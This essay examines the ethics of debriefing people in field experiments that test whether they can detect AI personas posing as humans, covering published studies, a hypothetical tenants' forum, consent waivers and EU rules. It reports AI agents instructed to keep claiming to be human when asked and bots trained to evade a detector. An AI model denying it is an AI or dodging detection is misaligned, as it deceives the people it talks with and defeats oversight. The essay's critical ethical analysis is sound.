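# Debriefing People in Field Experiments on Whether They Can Detect AI Agents

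## How these experiments work and what debriefing is

Debriefing means explaining to participants, after their part in a study ends, what the researchers did and why, and answering their questions. Psychologists have long used it to end experiments that need a cover story. It has become an issue again because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write well enough to pass for people, and researchers want to know who notices.

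To test whether people can detect AI agents, researchers create an *AI persona*, an account or correspondent that an AI system runs and that presents itself as a human being. They then place it among people and watch what happens. Sometimes those people have signed up for a study. In a *field experiment*, which takes place where people already live, work or talk, they may not know that a study is under way. Those who don't know are *unwitting participants*, and they first hear of the research when the researchers explain it to them, if the researchers ever do.

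An experiment can also involve people who never exchanged messages with the persona. A *bystander* saw the persona's messages. A *reliant third party* never encountered the persona but acted on what a deceived person said or decided. What the researchers owe each of them depends partly on what the experiment did and on how much anyone noticed.

### Why researchers hide the personas

People who run AI accounts for fraud or propaganda do not disclose that the accounts are AI. A researcher who wants to know whether ordinary users would spot such an account therefore cannot tell them to look for one. Truth-default theory, from communication research, holds that people presume others are honest until something triggers suspicion. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to humanness in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They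 argue that people in a text chat assume by default that the other party is human, and that warning them AI may be present would remove the default the researchers wanted to study.

*Phishing for the Truth*, a 2013 role-play experiment, measured the effect of a warning directly. It gave 117 people 50 emails to manage, and the researchers told only half of them that the study was about phishing (fraudulent email that imitates a trusted sender). The informed half handled the phishing emails better and took longer to decide. They had become better at telling phishing from genuine email, not just more suspicious of everything. This is harder to correct for than general suspicion, which researchers could adjust for by subtracting the extra false accusations. The warned group's score measures a different ability from spotting phishing without a warning. Managing an inbox in a role play differs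 from having a conversation, so the effect may be a different size with AI personas, but its direction is probably the same.

People often fail to detect AI even when they know it might be present. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests that show this. In one, judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a particular character. In a public guessing game with over 1.5 million players, people identified their partner correctly 68% of the time, and only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), judges who compared AI-written discussions with real Reddit threads failed to pick out the human one in 39% of cases. A warning therefore doesn't ensure that people can identify AI, but it does lead them to inspect messages they would otherwise simply have read.

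### Three designs

What participants know at the start separates these experiments into three kinds.

Some researchers recruit people, get their consent and tell them that AI may be present. These studies are often games. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, had groups of three to five middle-school students chat anonymously with an equal number of AI impostors that imitated them, and then vote on whom to eliminate. The students became more accurate with repeated exposure, even as the impostors imitated them more closely. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people into three-minute, four-way chats with AI agents and asked afterwards who the humans were. Accuracy was 0.721, but about half of those they marked as human were AIs.

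Other researchers recruit people and get their consent to a study, but don't tell them about the AI. These people are still *enrolled participants*, a term that covers anyone who agreed to take part, even if the researchers withheld some facts. A *review board*, the committee that judges research on people (in the United States an institutional review board, or IRB), has approved the withholding in advance. The researchers can use the last screen of the session to tell participants about the AI.

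None of this is in place on a live platform. People there don't know they are being studied and have their own reasons for being there, which makes the setting realistic. Because they haven't agreed to take part, the researchers need a *consent waiver*, a review board's permission to study people without their informed consent. The 2024–25 persuasion experiment on Reddit was of this kind. Platform rules are another obstacle. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) note in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* that all the major social platforms ban bot accounts and covert influence campaigns, and give this as their reason for using a research site instead.

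The detection figures below therefore come from enrolled people. They are a rough guide, at best, to what unwitting ones would notice.

### What enrolled participants noticed

The longest of the recent experiments ran for five days on DartPost, a site that mimics mainstream social media for research purposes. Kumar and colleagues ran it, and La Gatta and colleagues analysed how well the participants detected bots. The researchers mixed 225 people recruited in the United States with 80 bots, and 86 of the people actively took part. The bots promoted four messages, among them support for a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food, and had learned by trial and error to spread their message while evading an automatic detector. At the end of each day, a survey asked participants which accounts they suspected and offered a bonus for accuracy, so by the first evening they knew to look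 for bots.

On the first day, the DartPost participants filed five reports, all of them wrong. They may have spent the day reading and only then considered who was real, but it is just as likely that one day gave them too little evidence. From the second day their performance was stable, with no sign of learning. Schumacher and colleagues' students did learn, possibly because a screen after each game showed them who had been human, whereas nobody told the DartPost participants whether their reports were right. The two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure, but the contrast is a plausible reason to think that experience with AI personas teaches people little until somebody gives them the answer.

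In the next experiment, nobody mentioned AI until the end. Two papers appear to describe it, the 2026 paper on socially fluent AI and *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), so their results should not count as two independent findings. Both use the same pseudonyms and report the same pilot test with the same average rating. Both also report 905 participants, though the 2025 paper gives this as the number left after exclusions and the 2026 paper as the number enrolled.

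Adults recruited online chatted by text in groups of three for ten minutes about a survival exercise, a self-driving-car dilemma or the plot of a film. In some groups, one or two members were AI agents, either supportive or contrarian. Everyone appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The agents checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time. They were instructed to use casual language with occasional imperfections, and to keep pretending to be human if anyone asked.

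Afterwards the participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI. In the 2025 analysis they labelled 30.8% of the AI teammates as AI, and nearly the same share of the human teammates (27.6%). The 2026 analysis, restricted to 786 people with usable records and 1,572 judgments, gives 31.7% and 27.6%. The chat logs did contain clues, since a statistical model working from them picked out the AI in 95.3% of the mixed groups it analysed, where guessing would give 33.3%. The participants had relied on response speed, fluency and how scripted a teammate seemed, none of which had much to do with whether the teammate was AI.

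Participants could be affected by an AI agent without noticing it. One contrarian agent in a group lowered the human members' psychological safety, their sense that they could speak up without penalty, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation compared with all-human groups. The main results held when Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well each participant detected AI. Someone can leave such a study feeling worse about "Stuart", or about their own contribution, without knowing why.

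Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game, a harder test in which the AI imitates a specific person and the judges are that person's friends. A judge chats with two players, one supposedly the real friend and the other an impersonator, and has to say which is which. The researchers built a system from ten years of the lead author's messages and recruited 20 of his friends in pairs. In one setup, the AI took the lead author's place while a friend imitated him, and the judges chose the AI as the real person in 7 of 10 games. In another, the lead author played against the AI, and the judges correctly identified him in 13 of 20 games. With samples this small, neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance, so the study does not establish that the AI passes for him better than a friend does or worse than he does himself.

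These judges knew that someone was pretending but not that it might be a machine, so unlike forum users, they were on guard. The system also ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model long out of date by late 2026. Both facts suggest that a current system would pass as human more easily among unsuspecting people.

### Counting what people notice

A researcher can wait for people to speak up, or can ask them.

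Waiting for people to voice suspicion unprompted avoids planting the idea, so any accusation in the thread or complaint to a moderator is their own. But people who suspect may simply stop replying, and those who find out late may feel foolish and say nothing. *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023), a deception study in a real setting, found that people who had fallen for the email told nobody. On DartPost, which had a daily survey and offered a bonus, nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Bots made up 16.7% of the accounts that nobody reported, compared with 26.2% of all accounts, so the absence of reports was only weak evidence that an account was human. It should be weaker still on a live forum with no survey or bonus.

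A research team that counts accusations of being AI against its personas also needs a baseline, which is the number of such accusations against ordinary members over the same weeks. Without it, the team could easily mistake a general rise in suspicion for detection. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) searched 75,777 conversations on an Indian crisis helpline staffed by trained human counsellors. Clients suspected AI in 1,157 of them, or 1.5%, and the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Most of these suspicions look like false alarms, though a few may have had some basis, since the helpline opened many chats with automated messages and a counsellor might have broken the rules by drafting a reply with AI.

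A sincere question can sound like this message from a client of the helpline: "Seriously please don't lie I don't want ai". If a persona denies being an AI to someone who asks like this, the researchers have deceived that person twice, the second time in reply to a direct request for the truth.

The alternative to waiting is a direct question. Yan and colleagues used "I believe Kevin was: Human / AI / Not sure", and the same for each teammate. Two rates come out of the answers. A *hit* is an AI that the person calls an AI, and a *false alarm* is a human whom the person calls an AI. Hits alone mean little, because someone who calls everybody a bot scores 100%. Signal detection theory therefore combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

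d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.50) is 0, and proportions below one half give negative numbers. A d′ of 0 means a person cannot tell AIs from humans. Someone who correctly identified 69% of the AIs but mistook 31% of the humans for AIs would score about 1. Yan and colleagues found a d′ of 0.117 in the 2026 analysis, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257, which includes zero.

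About one in six answers was "not sure", and the 2025 paper counts these as errors. Its detection index is the share of AIs correctly identified plus the share of humans correctly identified, minus one, so zero means chance. The overall rates, 30.8% for AIs and 55.8% for humans, give an index of −0.13, which looks worse than guessing, although the same people's d′ is slightly positive. This difference comes from the scoring. Researchers who plan to tell participants how well they did should decide beforehand how to score "not sure" answers.

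Asking participants "was this account an AI?", rather than waiting for them to raise the suspicion themselves, alerts them to the possibility. Wellyanto and colleagues put such a question to their 20 participants just before revealing the truth, and 6 reported having suspected an AI. The researchers call this a primed, retrospective report, and they had no false-alarm rate from the all-human round to compare it with. The effect of prompting could be large. Unprompted helpline clients suspected human counsellors of being AI in about 1.5% of conversations, while participants in the group-chat experiment, whose form listed "AI" as an option, gave that label to 27.6% of their human teammates. These were different people in very different situations, so the gap doesn't measure priming, but it is wide enough to be a reason for caution about treating prompted answers as a record of what people thought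 at the time.

Asking people which accounts they think are AI discloses more on a live platform than in a laboratory. The question tells members that someone has been studying them and which accounts might be bots, and the first members to receive it can tell the others. To measure the false-alarm rate, the researcher must also ask about real people. The label "Kevin" was used for only ten minutes, but a forum member whose name appears on a list of possible bots still has to deal with the other members afterwards. Because sending the survey begins to disclose the experiment, the researcher needs to plan the survey and the explanation together.

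### What debriefing has to do

A full debriefing does two jobs, and they can pull against each other.

*Dehoaxing* corrects the false beliefs that the study created. Studies with AI personas usually create at least two kinds. Participants believe that they were talking to a human, and they may also believe the persona's stories about a life it never had or its false claims about the world. Learning that "Bob" was a program does not tell them which of Bob's statements to discard. The Personal Imitation Game created another false belief, because the researchers told the two friends that they were playing together in the last round when each was playing separately against the author and his imitation.

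*Desensitising* eases distress, including distress at having been fooled. For the group-chat participants, this might mean explaining that the teammate who kept objecting was following instructions, and that statistical software could detect the AI in the transcripts but hardly any people could. Yan and colleagues describe a debriefing that told participants about the AI teammates and the reason for the deception, and gave them contact details and support resources. Nobody complained, which is mildly reassuring, though silence after a debriefing is open to the same doubts as silence during an experiment.

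The conflict comes from *inflicted insight*, unwelcome knowledge about oneself that a study or its debriefing forces on a person. A man learns that he picked a program over a friend he has known for a decade. A woman who sought sympathy online learns that she confided in a machine or, if the researchers publish results for each account, that other members thought a machine wrote her posts. These people were deceived before the debriefing but may have felt no harm. Dehoaxing, by correcting their false belief, causes the hurt that desensitising then has to address. Enrolled participants at least accepted some risk of surprise when they signed up.

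### A tenants' forum as a test case

An invented study makes the difficulties concrete. A university team wants to know whether members of an online advice forum for tenants can detect AI personas. It creates 10 of them, each with a name and a renting history, and runs them for 42 days. Together they post 600 comments, about 60 per persona, on deposits, repairs and disputes with landlords. No member knows about the study. The people it touches are these:

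- 400 members who reply to a persona, and so are unwitting participants;
- about 5,000 bystanders, who read the comments without replying;
- 60 members who pass a persona's claim to someone off the forum, such as a flatmate or a parent. Anyone who then acts on the claim is a reliant third party.

Suppose that the team finally asks the 400 about one persona and one ordinary member each. They call the persona an AI in 30% of cases and the human an AI in 25%. Then:

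z(0.30) = −0.524

z(0.25) = −0.674

d′ = −0.524 − (−0.674) = 0.15

A total of 120 members correctly call a persona an AI, and 100 wrongly call a neighbour one. Another 280 do not call the persona an AI, though some of them will have had doubts they didn't mention. If the judgments are independent, the 95% confidence interval for d′ is roughly −0.04 to 0.34, so the team cannot rule out that members were guessing.

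The team also cannot tell from these answers who relied on which claims. A tenant may have followed a persona's advice about withholding rent despite suspecting it was an AI, or ignored the advice without suspecting anything. The 60 people who passed a claim on extended the study to others whose names the team does not know. No one on the forum has agreed to take part in the study when the first persona starts posting.

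## Checking whether people may be studied without consent

Before the first persona posts on the tenants' forum, the university team needs permission to study people who have not consented. In the United States, the team must ask a review board for a consent waiver under the Common Rule, a regulation on human research shared by many federal departments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) version lists the conditions for a waiver at 45 CFR 46.116(f)(3). One condition concerns what researchers tell people afterwards, so the decision to grant a waiver is partly a decision about debriefing.

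### Who counts as a subject

Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, a person becomes a human subject when a researcher obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and then uses it, or when a researcher obtains their identifiable private information. Interaction includes communicating with the person, and intervention includes manipulating their environment for research purposes.

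Reading a public forum often falls outside these definitions, because people who post there have little reason to expect that nobody is observing them. But when the team posts there as ten invented tenants, the 400 members who reply to a persona are subjects, because the team prompts their replies and then analyses them. They would be subjects even if replying to a program did not count as communicating with a researcher, because the team also changes their environment in order to study them.

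The 5,000 bystanders are a harder case because the personas changed the forum they were reading. They become subjects only if the team obtains information about them, for instance by logging their votes. The flatmates and parents who hear a persona's claim second-hand are not subjects, because the team learns nothing about them. The waiver test covers risk to subjects, so a board could apply all of it without considering a flatmate who stops paying rent. The rule also requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others", but that helps only after something has gone wrong.

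### Why the exemption for benign interventions does not apply

Some studies are exempt from most of the Common Rule, and one exemption may seem to fit these experiments. It covers *benign behavioural interventions*, which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. The researcher must also have no reason to expect that people will be offended or embarrassed. The regulation gives playing an online game as an example, and a few friendly comments about deposits may seem about as harmless.

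But the exemption applies only when an adult subject "prospectively agrees to the intervention and information collection". Unwitting participants have not agreed, however harmless the comments are. If a study deceives its subjects, they must also have agreed in advance to take part knowing that they would be unaware of, or misled about, its nature or purposes. The forum study has smaller problems too, since 42 days is hard to call brief and the team cannot tell which members are adults.

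Studies with enrolled participants can meet these conditions. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, a US university's guidance for its researchers, describes a deception close to that of a detection study, in which participants believe they are competing against another participant but are playing against a computer. Researchers could run a short game like this under the exemption if the consent form warned people that they would be misled about something.

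If the form contains no such warning, researchers need a board to approve an *alteration* of consent, which lets them leave out or change parts of the usual information. Alterations and waivers must pass the same test, but a study passes more easily if people knowingly joined it.

### What a board has to find

To waive consent, a board must find, and document, that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
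- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with that information in a non-identifiable form;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
- whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information after participation.

These phrases leave a lot to judgment. The most useful guide to them is a January 2008 letter from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), and HHS still publishes it. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) describes SACHRP as a body of expert volunteers, formed in 2003 to advise the agencies that regulate this kind of research. Its recommendations to the HHS Secretary never had the force of law, and HHS terminated the committee effective 31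 March 2025. A board may still find the letter's reasoning persuasive, and it is more specific than anything in the regulation. The letter uses an older numbering and covers only four conditions, because a later revision of the regulation added the one about identifiable information.

### Minimal risk

Risk is minimal when the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The natural argument that the forum study meets this standard is that people come across bots and bad advice online every day, so ten more bots add nothing unusual.

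SACHRP took a stricter view of what counts as ordinary. It read the benchmark as the daily life of the average person in the general population, not of the people being studied. Researchers therefore may not expose tenants to more risk just because those tenants already live with the threat of eviction. When a board estimates the harm, however, it should consider who the participants are and how vulnerable they are. For example, a wrong claim about withholding rent could get a tenant in arrears evicted, but it would not harm a homeowner.

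Suppose that 40 of the 400 members who reply to a persona act on something it told them about rent, and that one in 20 of those claims is wrong. Two tenants, or one in 200 of those who replied, then act on a false claim. The definition covers the magnitude of a harm as well as its probability, so it matters that a tenant could lose a home, which is more than an ordinary discomfort. The team could answer that human members get the law wrong too. This is a fair point if the personas are at least as accurate as the members, which the team could check by having a housing adviser grade a sample of comments from both.

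The adviser could also approve every legal claim before a persona posts it, which would considerably reduce the risk. SACHRP wanted boards to take such precautions into account. Some risk would remain, though. If a persona writes that it withheld rent and its landlord gave in, the story is false even if the law in it is right, and a reader may find the story more convincing than the law.

The risk estimate should also include the discomfort of finding out about the study. Even if the team plans never to tell anyone, members can learn of it from a moderator, a journalist or the published paper, so I would not count on secrecy to keep the risk minimal.

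### Could consenting people answer the question?

A covert study most needs a good argument for meeting the practicability condition. According to SACHRP, the research itself must be impracticable without a waiver of consent, not just the task of obtaining consent. Convenience, cost and speed are not enough on their own. A team can meet the condition by showing that disclosing the purpose would bias people so much that the results would mean little, but the committee also wanted a justifiable reason why researchers could not use a population able to consent.

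The forum team will say that people who know about the study are no longer unsuspecting. *Phishing for the Truth* supports this, since warning people changed how well they could tell phishing from genuine email. But this doesn't show that every question about detection needs people who don't know they are being studied.

| Question about detection | Can enrolled participants answer it? |
|---|---|
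| Can people tell AI messages from human ones when they are looking for them? | Yes, with full disclosure |
| Which cues do people use, and does feedback make them more accurate? | Yes, with full disclosure |
| Can people who had no warning say afterwards which of their contacts were AI? | Yes, if a board lets researchers withhold the AI until the end |
| Do people get better over several weeks of contact? | Probably, on a research site, at greater cost |
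| How often do people voice suspicion when nobody has asked? | In part, since joining any study may put them on guard |
| What do moderators and long-standing members do once a suspicion spreads? | Mostly not, because this depends on an existing community |

The team has a weak case for a consent waiver for its planned survey of the 400 members. Yan and colleagues asked people who had consented to a study much the same question, and their estimate of d′ was more precise than the forum survey's would be. The forum study would also involve about 5,400 people without their consent.

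Results could still differ in a live forum. Yan and colleagues' participants had ten minutes with each other, whereas forum members could read 60 comments from each persona over six weeks, and regulars know how tenants usually describe their troubles. Forum members might detect AI agents better than the enrolled participants did, and they could hardly do much worse, because the participants' d′ was already close to zero. The strongest scientific reason for using a real forum is therefore the possibility that its members are good at detecting AI agents, and the team should have some evidence of that before it asks for a waiver.

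Some designs fall between the laboratory and the covert study. Researchers could recruit tenants to a panel and tell them that, at some point in the next six months, they may receive private messages that are not what they seem. The personas would write only to panel members, so no bystanders would be involved. Members would probably be wary at first and less so later, and researchers could vary the delay before the first message to find out how long the wariness lasts. Researchers could also count the accusations that forum members already make against one another, as Shah and colleagues did with helpline clients. This requires no personas, but the researchers would seldom know which accused accounts really were AI.

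These alternatives cannot fully reproduce spontaneous suspicion in a community that does not know it is being observed. That suspicion matters to a moderator who wants to know whether members' reports are enough to catch AI accounts. This question is much narrower than whether people can detect AI, and a waiver of consent should cover only what is needed to answer it.

A team can get around the practicability condition by defining its aims so that consent is impossible. SACHRP judged practicability against the research as the protocol defines it, and an aim such as "to measure detection by unwitting forum members" rules out consent by definition. A board can counter this by asking what anyone would do differently if the results from the forum differed from those from enrolled participants. William & Mary requires its researchers to describe the alternatives to deception they considered and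 explain why they rejected them, so they have to address at least part of that question.

### Identifiable information

The condition on identifiable information applies only if the team uses *private* information that it can readily link to a person. Comments on an open forum may not count as private, but private messages probably would. It is less clear whether a username makes someone identifiable. Many usernames hide a person's identity, but some people use the same one across many sites, and anyone with a search engine can often trace a quoted comment to its author.

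The team needs usernames to match members' replies to their survey answers and to contact members afterwards. It could replace the usernames with codes in the research data and keep the key in a separate file. If it destroyed the key right away, it could no longer debrief anyone individually or remove the data of someone who objects. William & Mary likewise notes that withdrawal is not feasible when researchers have collected data without identifiers. The better way to protect people here is to delete the key after the debriefing, once the time for withdrawing has passed.

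### Rights and welfare

SACHRP read the question of whether a waiver harms people's rights and welfare as covering more than injury. It told boards to check whether any other law gives people a right to consent. Boards should then consider whether the subject population, in general, would object if it knew of the waiver and its purpose, and whether it would expect the waiver to harm its welfare.

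One of the committee's examples is the placenta, which has special significance in some cultures. Using placental samples without consent might wrong a community with such a culture even though nobody is physically harmed. An advice forum is far less solemn, but its members may well care that the sympathy and experience they find there come from other tenants. If the forum's rules ban bots, that is direct evidence that members care about this.

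To help a board judge whether people would object, the team could describe the study to people on a similar forum, including the deception and the plan for afterwards, and ask whether they would mind being in it. Suppose 64 of 200 object, which is 32%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 39%. Most people would accept the study, so the population "in general" does not object. Yet at that rate, about 128 of the 400 people who reply to a persona would be taking part in something they would have refused. SACHRP gave no threshold, and there may not be a right one, but a board is likely to think harder if it sees the number 128 than if it sees only that "a majority had no objection". People who imagine a deception may also be more relaxed or more indignant about it than people who have just discovered one, so the survey could misjudge how many would object.

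### Information afterwards

The last condition, providing information afterwards, is easy to overlook. The Congressional Research Service (2026) left it out when it summarised the waiver test for Congress, listing minimal risk, rights and welfare, and practicability.

SACHRP took this condition to be about debriefing. It said that "whenever appropriate" requires a board to consider debriefing each time it reviews a waiver, but does not require every study to debrief. It thought the condition would usually not apply to a review of existing records. It suggested that boards might want to apply it to deception research, where telling people afterwards may be ethically required or simply respectful. The forum study clearly involves deception, so a team that does not want to debrief people should have to explain why.

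Individual institutions can be stricter. At William & Mary, researchers who use deception must tell participants afterward what was false or withheld, and let them withdraw their data where feasible. The guidance assumes that participants enrolled, and its suggested methods, such as the last page of a survey, are hard to use with strangers on a forum.

As first designed, the tenants' study should not get a waiver of consent, because people who agreed to take part could supply its main result and nobody checks the personas' legal claims. The team could address both problems by making unprompted accusations the main outcome, keeping the survey as a secondary measure, and having a housing adviser approve each legal claim. A board could reasonably grant a waiver for that version, though another board might refuse it over the invented personal stories alone. If the study were approved, the team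 would still have to decide whether and how to tell the members about it.

### Research outside the Common Rule

Many people who might run such an experiment don't need a waiver of consent under the Common Rule, which covers only research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that uses its own money to test AI personas on its own users is usually not covered, even if a university would have to submit the same experiment for review. Universities often apply the same standards to research that the rule doesn't cover, but that obligation comes from university policy.

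The rule's definition of research also excludes journalism that focuses on specific individuals and authorised operations in support of intelligence or national security. The rule covers research abroad only if it has the necessary connection to a US department. The Reddit persuasion experiment, for instance, went through ethics review at the University of Zurich. These limits don't show that people outside the rule are owed less, since a tenant misled by a company's persona has the same false beliefs as one misled by a university's.

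The rules may also change. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS said it was considering changes to the Common Rule, including wider exemptions for certain low-risk research. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article hostile to the plan, was still waiting for the proposed text on 20 September 2026. Anyone planning a study should check whether a new exemption still requires participants to agree to deception in advance, because that requirement currently brings covert persona studies before a review board.

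### Canada and Europe

Canada's national policy on research ethics, the Tri-Council Policy Statement or TCPS 2, has a similar test but a firmer rule on debriefing. Under its 2022 edition, a board may approve a departure from the usual consent requirements if the risk is minimal, the change is unlikely to harm participants' welfare, and researchers could not properly address their question if they had to obtain consent first. Researchers must then debrief participants, and let them refuse consent and ask for the withdrawal of their data, whenever doing so is possible, practicable and appropriate. A Canadian team could still seek an exception by arguing that debriefing is impracticable.

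European data protection law focuses instead on what happens to people's personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever collects such data to tell people who is using it and for what purpose. When researchers obtain the data from a source other than the people themselves, such as a platform's archive, Article 14 allows an exception if informing people would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. Researchers who use this exception must protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information they would have given them.

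When researchers collect data directly from people, Article 13 of the GDPR requires them to inform those people at the time of collection. The regulation took effect in 2018 without an exception to this article for research. European regulators' guidance treats data gathered by observing someone as collected from that person, so forum members' replies to a persona probably fall under Article 13. The European Commission proposed adding a research exception in November 2025, so the current text is worth checking. Even full compliance would not amount to a debriefing, because a notice that a university is analysing forum posts may satisfy data protection law without telling anyone that "Bob" was a program.

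Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) reports that Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, with only certain obligations deferred. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, so an experiment on an American forum with European members could fall under it. A research team could count as a provider, as well as the company behind the language model. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that combining a model with other components, such as a user interface, produces an AI system in the Act's sense.

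Whether the forum personas are exempt from this duty depends on the Act's research exclusions. Article 2(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research and development. Personas built for one study and then shut down seem to fit. A commercial companion bot used in an experiment does not, because other AI systems remain subject to the Act when researchers use them, according to a recital in the AI Act Explorer. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so it is little help to a team on a live forum.

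Even the exclusion for purpose-built systems may not apply here. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the transparency duties still apply if a system's outputs are also used outside the scientific research context. The team uses the personas' comments as research material, but tenants use them as advice about their homes, and a regulator could treat that second use as either part of the experiment or outside it. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on 20 July 2026, and a European team would want a lawyer to read them before it posted anything. If Article 50 applies, debriefing cannot make up for the missing disclosure, because people must be informed no later than their first interaction with the system.

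## Deciding whether to tell people afterwards

If a review board grants a waiver for the revised forum study, the team must inform members afterwards "whenever appropriate", and people can disagree about when that is. The easiest course is to switch off the personas and say nothing. Ten accounts would go quiet, as forum accounts often do, and probably nobody would ask why.

Most of the literature on whether researchers may forgo debriefing concerns laboratory studies, whose participants had at least agreed to take part in a study. In a 2013 article quoted in Um's *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (2024), the ethicists Roseanna Sommers and Franklin Miller gave debriefing four purposes: dehoaxing participants, desensitising them, justifying the deception to them, and letting them withdraw their data.

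### Reasons to tell people

The central argument for telling the forum's members has these steps:

- Each member has a claim to decide whether to take part in research, and a claim that researchers do not mislead them.
- The team overrode both claims. The waiver makes this permissible, but the members gave nothing up.
- The members still hold false beliefs that came from the team, and the team still holds data that they never agreed to provide.
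- Only the team knows this, so nobody else can put it right.
- People who override someone's claims for a good reason should still put right what they can, unless the cost would be out of all proportion.
- The team should therefore tell the members what it did.

The step that needs the most defence is the claim that researchers who override people's claims for a good reason should still tell them afterwards. A passer-by who breaks a car window to free an overheating dog does the right thing, but most people would still expect them to leave a note on the windscreen. A team that agrees about the car but sees no need to tell the forum's members about its experiment has to explain how the two cases differ.

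None of these steps assumes that anyone was harmed. Um therefore thinks the team may have something to put right, even though the board will have approved the study partly because it could do very little harm. Um argues that people's interest in being in touch with reality gives them a right not to be deceived, which others can infringe without hurting them. A woman with no plans for the money in her bank account still has a right not to be deceived about how much is there. Um accepts that a serious enough purpose can override this right.

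Apart from a general interest in truth, the reasons for correcting a false belief depend on what the belief might lead to. A tenant may act on a persona's invented story about a landlord who backed down. If a member believes that "Bob" keeps a bicycle in his hallway, the general interest in truth is the team's only reason to contact them, and it is a weak one.

If the deception wronged the members, the team may also owe them an apology. Miller, Gluck and Wendler (2008) argued for one. Benham (2008), in *Moral accountability and debriefing*, replied that most researchers have no duty to apologise and can use debriefing to define their relationship with participants without showing remorse. Um objects that a team that planned the deception and would plan it again is not sorry. This is a good reason to leave "we apologise" out of a form letter, but it doesn't justify sending nothing, because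 the team can still explain what it did and why it thought this was justified, and members can then disagree.

Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) is the best-known defence of this kind of accountability. As Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Bok starts from the benefit everyone gets from living among people who mostly tell the truth. Liars are free riders because they want others to keep telling the truth while they make an exception for themselves. AI personas depend on other people's honesty in the same way. "Bob" passes for a tenant because nearly everyone else on a tenants' forum is one.

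Bok allows some lies. She asks whether reasonable people would accept the liar's reasons if they knew them. She wants the liar to consult real people where possible, including some with a different outlook, because liars too easily convince themselves that a lie is justified, and the people they lied to seldom agree when they find out. When consulting beforehand is impossible, the liar can sometimes offer the justification afterwards, and in an experiment the natural time to do this is the debriefing.

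Bok's test does not by itself require a debriefing, though. The team could describe the study to a panel of outsiders, win their approval and still tell the members nothing. A debriefing is required only if the people who were deceived should be among those who judge the deception. This seems right, since they know things about its effects that no panel could imagine. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that publicity requirements are question-begging and too demanding, but his target is the idea that a moral theory must be fit to be made public. A moral theory that works better when few people believe it is a very different case from a study that invented ten tenants.

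### Reasons for silence

Debriefing can upset people who would otherwise never have learned that "Bob" was a program. Radford University accordingly tells its researchers that debriefing may be inappropriate if it could do more harm than the deception did. *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* (2012) describes a randomised trial whose researchers had the same worry, because their debriefing would reveal an infringement of rights that participants did not know about. They found no evidence that the debriefing did harm. They also warned against making assumptions about participants who did not read it, since those people might have been unconcerned or very concerned.

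Silence prevents distress only if it lasts. Call the distress of hearing about the study from the team 1 unit. If members who hear about it from someone else suffer *k* units, and the chance of this is *q*, then silence produces less expected distress only when

*q* × *k* < 1

If people would be twice as upset to hear the news from a journalist as from the research team, staying silent causes less expected distress than telling them only if the chance of the news getting out is below one half. The team intends to publish, so it can hardly promise that. These numbers are guesses, but a team that argues for silence on grounds of distress should supply its own estimates.

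A debriefing may not be enough for some people. Clarke (1999), in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, cites evidence that debriefing eases the discomfort of a deceptive study but doesn't fully reverse the bad feelings of people prone to think badly of themselves. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, which concerns experiments that make participants feel ostracised, advises researchers to use only debriefing procedures that have already proved effective, and to check people's well-being afterwards. Both papers give reasons to avoid hurtful deceptions, but little reason to withhold a debriefing, because a member whom a persona has already upset gains nothing from never learning why. If the team knows that a particular member is in crisis, it can make an exception for that member and still tell everyone else.

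Debriefing also creates privacy risks. The team has to keep usernames for longer, and a withdrawal can reveal someone's identity. A blogger quoted by the Responsible Data Forum gives the example of someone who persuades a cousin to drop out of a study, compares the data before and after, and may then be able to work out which "anonymous" participant she was. The team can prevent this by releasing no data until the time for withdrawing has passed, so that nobody has an earlier version to compare. A public notice that names the personas is harder to make safe, because anyone could look up "Bob" and read what other members told him. The team can write privately to the people who replied, but it can't easily tell bystanders which comments to disregard without pointing to them.

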